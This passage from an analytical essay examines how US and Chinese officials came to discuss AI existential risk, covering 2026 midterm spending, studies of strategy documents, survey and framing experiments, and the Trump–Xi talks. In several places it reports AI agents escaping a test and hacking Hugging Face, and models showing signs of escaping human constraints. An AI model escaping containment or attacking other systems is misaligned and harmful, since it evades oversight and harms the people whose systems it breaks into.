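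South Carolina was the exception. Graham received more from pro-AI groups than any other candidate in the country, and her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, did not consider Graham an especially strong supporter of AI and attributed the spending to the industry's desperation to keep its allies. In October Altman, whose company's president was one of the network's main donors, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

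Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two populist groups critical of AI, campaigned against eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Most would probably have lost anyway, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and groups sceptical of AI had spent about $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. The swing to the Democrats also explains many of the accelerationists' defeats, and Public First's candidate in Alabama lost too.

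In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks that anger over data centres helped the Democrats to win. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) partly disagrees, judging that AI decided few votes outside the ballot measures and some local races. Hashim's view is compatible with the exit poll, since a voter may call an issue a major factor and still vote for their usual party. The anger was mainly about data centres and jobs and should not be credited to the safety community's arguments about superintelligence, although that community may benefit from it.

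Hashim thinks strong AI legislation became much more likely on election night, because Democrats are more willing to regulate the industry. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million. Its best remaining protection against federal AI laws was Trump, whose veto Congress can override only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

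## What surveys and policy documents show about officials' beliefs

As President Trump's case shows, an official's position on a bill is a poor guide to what they expect from AI. Researchers have looked for better evidence in government strategies, interviews and experiments. All of these provide only indirect evidence of belief, and each has different gaps.

### What four national strategies have in common

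Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 official documents: five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. The documents range from China's national AI plan of July 2017 to an American announcement of June 2021. The two researchers read them all closely, grouped the recurring themes and worked out how the themes fitted together as an argument.

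Bareis and Katzenbach found nearly the same argument in China, France, Germany and the United States. It begins with the claim that AI is an unstoppable force. The Chinese plan predicts that AI "will profoundly change human society", and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced in 2018 that the revolution "is happening today". The next step is competition. German officials warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow", and the Pentagon warned that failing to adopt AI would leave American defences obsolete. The final step is that the country needs strong leadership because nobody knows how things will turn out. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this contradicts the first step, because leaders would have little to decide if AI were unstoppable.

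The four governments wanted different things from AI. German officials emphasised manufacturing, and French officials emphasised medicine and clean transport. The Americans promised to free companies from restrictions, while the Chinese planned systems to detect threats to public order early. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions tend to come true in part because governments fund them and then have to deliver what they promised.

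The argument resembles Vinge's, which also combined accelerating technology with competition between countries. But the passages that Bareis and Katzenbach quote are about industry, defence and public services, and a minister can think AI is inevitable in those areas without expecting machines to become too capable for humans to control. Officials also had older models for this language. Bareis and Katzenbach trace the awe in the strategies to nineteenth-century writing about railways, which long predates futurist movements.

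A government that considers AI overrated is unlikely to publish an AI strategy, so a study of strategies will mostly find enthusiasm. All 14 documents also predate ChatGPT.

Other researchers sort official texts into categories, so their results depend on how broad the categories are. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, borrows a distinction between "strong" and "weak" narratives. Weak narratives describe particular applications. Strong ones include superintelligence and the singularity, but also the much milder claim that AI is a powerful force whose harms require urgent action. A health official who calls for quick action on faulty diagnostic software could fall into the same category as someone who fears extinction. A count of strong narratives would therefore overstate the futurists' influence.

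### From manifestos to policies

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, started with the movements rather than the governments. They analysed one text from each of three groups. MIRI's *The Problem* represented people who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto represented accelerationists, and the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, represented critics of AI's present harms. They asked what future each text describes, who gains and loses, what part science plays, and how much choice people have.

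The three texts were surprisingly alike on the last question. Each treats the future as more or less settled except for whether people adopt its remedy. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments halt AI development, Andreessen expects abundance as long as governments don't interfere, and DAIR expects inequality to deepen unless affected communities resist.

Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same way of thinking in government policy. For example, Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models to regulate. They think this equates size with danger. The threshold may just be a practical choice, since regulators need one that a company can check before it trains a model, and there is no agreed scale for danger.

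They acknowledge that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries" and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. Their study therefore shows that the policies resemble the movements' ideas, but not that the movements even had contact with policymakers. Using one text per group also hides disagreement within the groups. For example, MIRI wants a halt, whereas other safety advocates helped design Britain's testing programme.

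### Counting a word after the White House changed it

Since September 2026, counts of how often US officials use the word "superintelligence" have revealed little about their beliefs, although counting looks more objective than picking out themes. That month, Trump renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence" in a speech to the UN General Assembly, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). Easy Mandarin News' *Trump Talks About AI* (2026), a short item for language learners, reports that he changed the name because he thought "artificial" sounded fake.

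On 29 September he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in official documents instead. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that regulators had 60 days to draft a legal definition, so agencies were supposed to use the term before it had one.

Federal agencies now use "super intelligence", Bostrom's word for a machine far beyond human ability, even for the software that sorts their mail. If a department mentioned AI in 200 documents in August and another 200 in October, a search for the term would find none of the August documents and all 200 from October, even if nobody in the department had changed their mind. Two weeks before the order, Trump had called the idea of robots taking over a hoax.

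Texts from before the order avoid this problem, but a count of mentions still gives equal weight to a legislator who mocks superintelligence and one who fears it. To tell them apart, someone has to read each passage and record the speaker's view of the idea.

### Asking officials what they think

Journalists and analysts often describe a shared belief in Washington. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributes the government's "scant interest in regulating AI" in June 2025 to a theory about beating China to superhuman intelligence. But the article also quotes a definition of winning in which the world consolidates around American technology. That is a goal about market share, which a government could achieve without anyone building a superintelligence.

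In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, Graylin describes a Washington "narrative" in which the first country to build human-level AI will use it to build better AI, this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and whoever owns the superintelligence will rule the world. Graylin thinks the narrative is false and harmful, and as a critic has a reason to state it in its boldest form. Some of the officials who talk about a race may believe only part of it.

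A questionnaire could test such descriptions if enough officials answered it. Suppose a researcher writes to all 535 members of Congress and 107 reply, of whom 43 (40%) expect superintelligence within ten years. If none of the other 428 members expect it, the true share is 8%, and if they all do, it is 88%. The researcher can narrow this range only by assuming that the members who didn't reply resemble those who did. Members who find the subject interesting are probably more likely to answer, which would push the figure up. The expert survey that Bostrom used had a similar weakness, because fewer than a third of the people invited replied. When the survey is of politicians, an assistant may also fill in the form.

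For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from government, industry, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. They found no single American, Chinese or German view of AI. National strategy documents present a more uniform picture because each is a single text that a government's ministries have agreed on. People who agree to an interview about AI have usually thought about it more than their colleagues have, so interviews are better for discovering the range of opinions and the reasons behind them than for measuring how common each opinion is.

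### Experiments on extinction framing

Critics of the safety community say that presenting AI as a threat to human survival distracts people from harms that AI already causes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

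Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a danger to human survival, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. The fourth group read nothing. All participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

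Reading about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was too uncertain to count as a clear result.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After correction for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. It disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential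 ones.

This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to distribute, but it is weaker evidence about governments. The participants were members of the public on a paid survey website who read five headlines and answered at once, whereas a senator may hear from lobbyists and advisers about AI for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive chatbots, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A committee that holds a hearing on extinction has less time for deepfakes, even if its members worry about both.

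Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy organisations or a political communications agency, report that the extinction message has not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see how the danger relates to their own lives. Concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Singularity University's example of thirty doubling steps was meant to overcome people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth.

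Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion fits the 2026 midterms, when data centres and jobs influenced voters more than superintelligence did. It also suggests that politicians who began to talk about extinction were seldom following their voters. They must have heard such talk from advisers, journalists, company executives or one another.

### Did advocates or machines change the language?

If advocacy changed officials' language, the change should follow letters, books and meetings. If progress in AI changed it, the change should follow new models and accidents. Comparing the dates is a simple way to check:

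| Period | Official language | Events in AI | Advocacy and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–November 2023 | Downing Street mentions "existential threats"; the UN secretary-general repeats the extinction warning | ChatGPT (November 2022); GPT-4 (March 2023) | Pause letter (March); extinction statement (May) |
| January–February 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order; Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety" | Models improve steadily | Campaign for SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 |
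| July 2026 | Xi Jinping calls for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" | Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills (spring) | Chinese and Western scientists warn jointly of AI attacks (April) |
| September 2026 | Trump renames AI but calls a takeover a hoax; he and Xi agree on a dialogue | OpenAI agents escape and hack Hugging Face (July) | Warnings from OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic staff; company heads call for slower development |
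| November 2026 | *Qiushi*, a Chinese Communist Party journal, warns of a threat to human survival; Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" | No event as closely tied to the warning as the July escape | Chinese media have reported the September warnings |

The first row cannot settle the question, because GPT-4 and the pause letter appeared a week apart. By the time of the Bletchley summit, existential risk had been a topic in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public bodies assess risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that the sequence began with ChatGPT, which attracted interest and investment, and that the faster development then made people worry. The proposal is about public debate, but it could also explain why prime ministers joined in.

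The years before ChatGPT are more informative, because advocates were already active while AI seemed far from dangerous. Yudkowsky's institute had been warning about self-improving AI since the early 2000s, yet the White House still set such fears aside in 2016. Official language had changed very little before ChatGPT, but several governments changed theirs within a year of its release. Visible progress in AI was therefore probably necessary for the change.

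This does not show that progress in AI was enough by itself to make officials worry about human extinction. Testing that would require a country where AI had advanced but nobody had yet argued that it might destroy humanity, and by 2022 that argument was available in any large bookshop. Without it, officials startled by ChatGPT might have talked only about jobs, cheating in schools and false information.

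The second row shows that elections matter too. Models kept improving through 2024 and safety advocates kept campaigning, but American officials began to talk less about danger because different people now held office. Officials who saw the same events also disagreed. While Downing Street was preparing to test models for catastrophic risks, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated, though it did not rule out a catastrophe, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

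By 2026, advocacy and developments in AI were no longer independent influences on beliefs. In May, a campaigner's column in *The Spectator*, reposted by QOSHE as *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), cited the announcement of Claude Mythos as evidence that AI was escaping human control. The column also gave readers a way to interpret the new model. Warnings from people inside AI companies are even harder to classify, since they are both advocacy and information about what the companies have built.

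### The talks between Trump and Xi

The American government, and possibly the Chinese government, began to discuss superintelligence by name in the autumn of 2026. Xi visited Washington on 24 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. It also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence".

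China's foreign ministry was more careful. It said that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), but used "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) also describes the new term as Trump's. The ministry's statement doesn't show whether Chinese officials accept what the term implies.

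The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. Both governments had a practical reason to talk, whatever they believed about superintelligence. AI agents had already broken out of a test and hacked another company, and a government that traced such an attack to the other country might mistake it for an act of war.

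### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, an essay in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") went further than either leader did. *Qiushi* is the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, and officials read it for guidance on what the party thinks. In the essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, on the challenges of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

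According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A year earlier, Oldenburg and Papyshev had contrasted China's approach, based on national development, with Western governments' interest in speculative existential risk, a contrast that is now less sharp.

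The essay looks like a natural test of whether such fears arise without Western futurists. Beijing has no obvious counterpart to the donors and fellowships that brought safety advocates into Senate offices. But China was never cut off from their ideas, and Chinese writers had been discussing them in print for at least two years:

- Yao and Zhang (姚 and 张, 2024), in *人工智能生存性风险*, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, described human extinction as the possible end point of AI's existential risks.
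- Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, discussed "superalignment", a term for controlling AI that is smarter than people, which OpenAI had made popular.
- Yu (余, 2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究*, a column on a large financial website, used the definition of existential risk from Bostrom's former institute at Oxford.

The clearest link is a conversation about superintelligence that *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, printed in January 2026 between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It was titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (彭 and 曾, 2026) ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"). China Daily's English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), introduces the conversation by referring to an open letter that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute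 had published such a statement three months before the Chinese version appeared. Zeng argued that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and that it is "better to slow down a bit". Readers of *People's Daily* could therefore find most of the *Qiushi* essay's argument about AI's goals ten months before that essay appeared.

Scientists also met in person. Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, in *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026), lists five international dialogues on AI safety since October 2023, two of them in Beijing and Shanghai. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, leading Western voices on AI risk, founded the dialogues with the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. CISS, a security research centre at the same university, has held talks with American experts that produced three reports on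 AI terminology. American policy groups wanted more contact of this kind. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren hoped to continue their work on loss of control at a Shanghai conference in July, but their hope of meeting officials does not show that they had persuaded any.

Western warnings reached a wider Chinese audience in September 2026. The news site Guancha reported at length on an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align highly capable AI (观察者网, 2026). The same day, the state-run *Global Times* reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, according to a translation by Cowhig (2026).

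Chinese writers in general therefore pass the test of contact easily, though nobody has shown which of these texts Qing Yuan read. The essay's wording is inconclusive. "Intelligence explosion" is I. J. Good's phrase, but Qing Yuan wrote *zhineng baofa*, which some Chinese readers take as the looser "intelligence burst". Yu's column uses *zhineng baozha*, the literal word for an explosion, and a writer copying from a translation of Western work would probably have done the same. Still, the idea of AI developing its own goals during such an event is very close to Bostrom's argument.

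Chinese writers can also reach similar worries through different reasoning. At a conference in July 2026, Xi asked how people should live with machines that begin to think. He compared AI to a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day, and wanted it to run both fast and steadily. Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, added in *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (新华社, 2026) that without reins such a horse might turn wild. In August Tang Shiqi, a dean at Peking University, took up Xi's question in a provincial party journal. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (唐, 2026), Tang argued that AI learns from human writing and so will reflect the deception, plunder and war described there, and that people should therefore first treat one another better. Tang attributes the danger to AI's resemblance to people, while Bostrom attributes it to a machine pursuing its aim too effectively.

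Events also shaped beliefs about AI risk. Fang Shimin, a well-known Chinese sceptic, thinks that talk of superintelligence destroying humanity comes from too much science fiction. But Fang (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, accepts that AI could get out of control, and cites the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face. He says people had started to pay attention because the prophets of doom, once mostly outsiders, now included people who built the systems. Qing Yuan's claim that models show signs of escaping human constraints could rest on the same incidents rather than on philosophical arguments.

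The warning is also useful to the Chinese government. It is one sentence in a long essay, after deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and Qing Yuan concludes from these dangers that no country can manage them alone. Qing Yuan then complains that a few rich countries have 87% of the world's large models, criticises unilateral export controls and praises a new international AI organisation in Shanghai. A threat to all humanity is a strong argument for global rules, and China wants a larger part in writing them. Qing Yuan may sincerely fear such a threat, but the essay would make sense even without that fear.

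Unlike Zeng, Qing Yuan did not call for slower development. According to jacquesthibs, the leaders of Chinese AI companies talk openly about self-improving systems, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". On 27 November, eight days after Xi and Trump met, the journal's website repeated the warning in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). The repetition makes an editorial oversight unlikely, but a rule restraining Zhipu would be much better evidence that officials in Beijing believed the warning.
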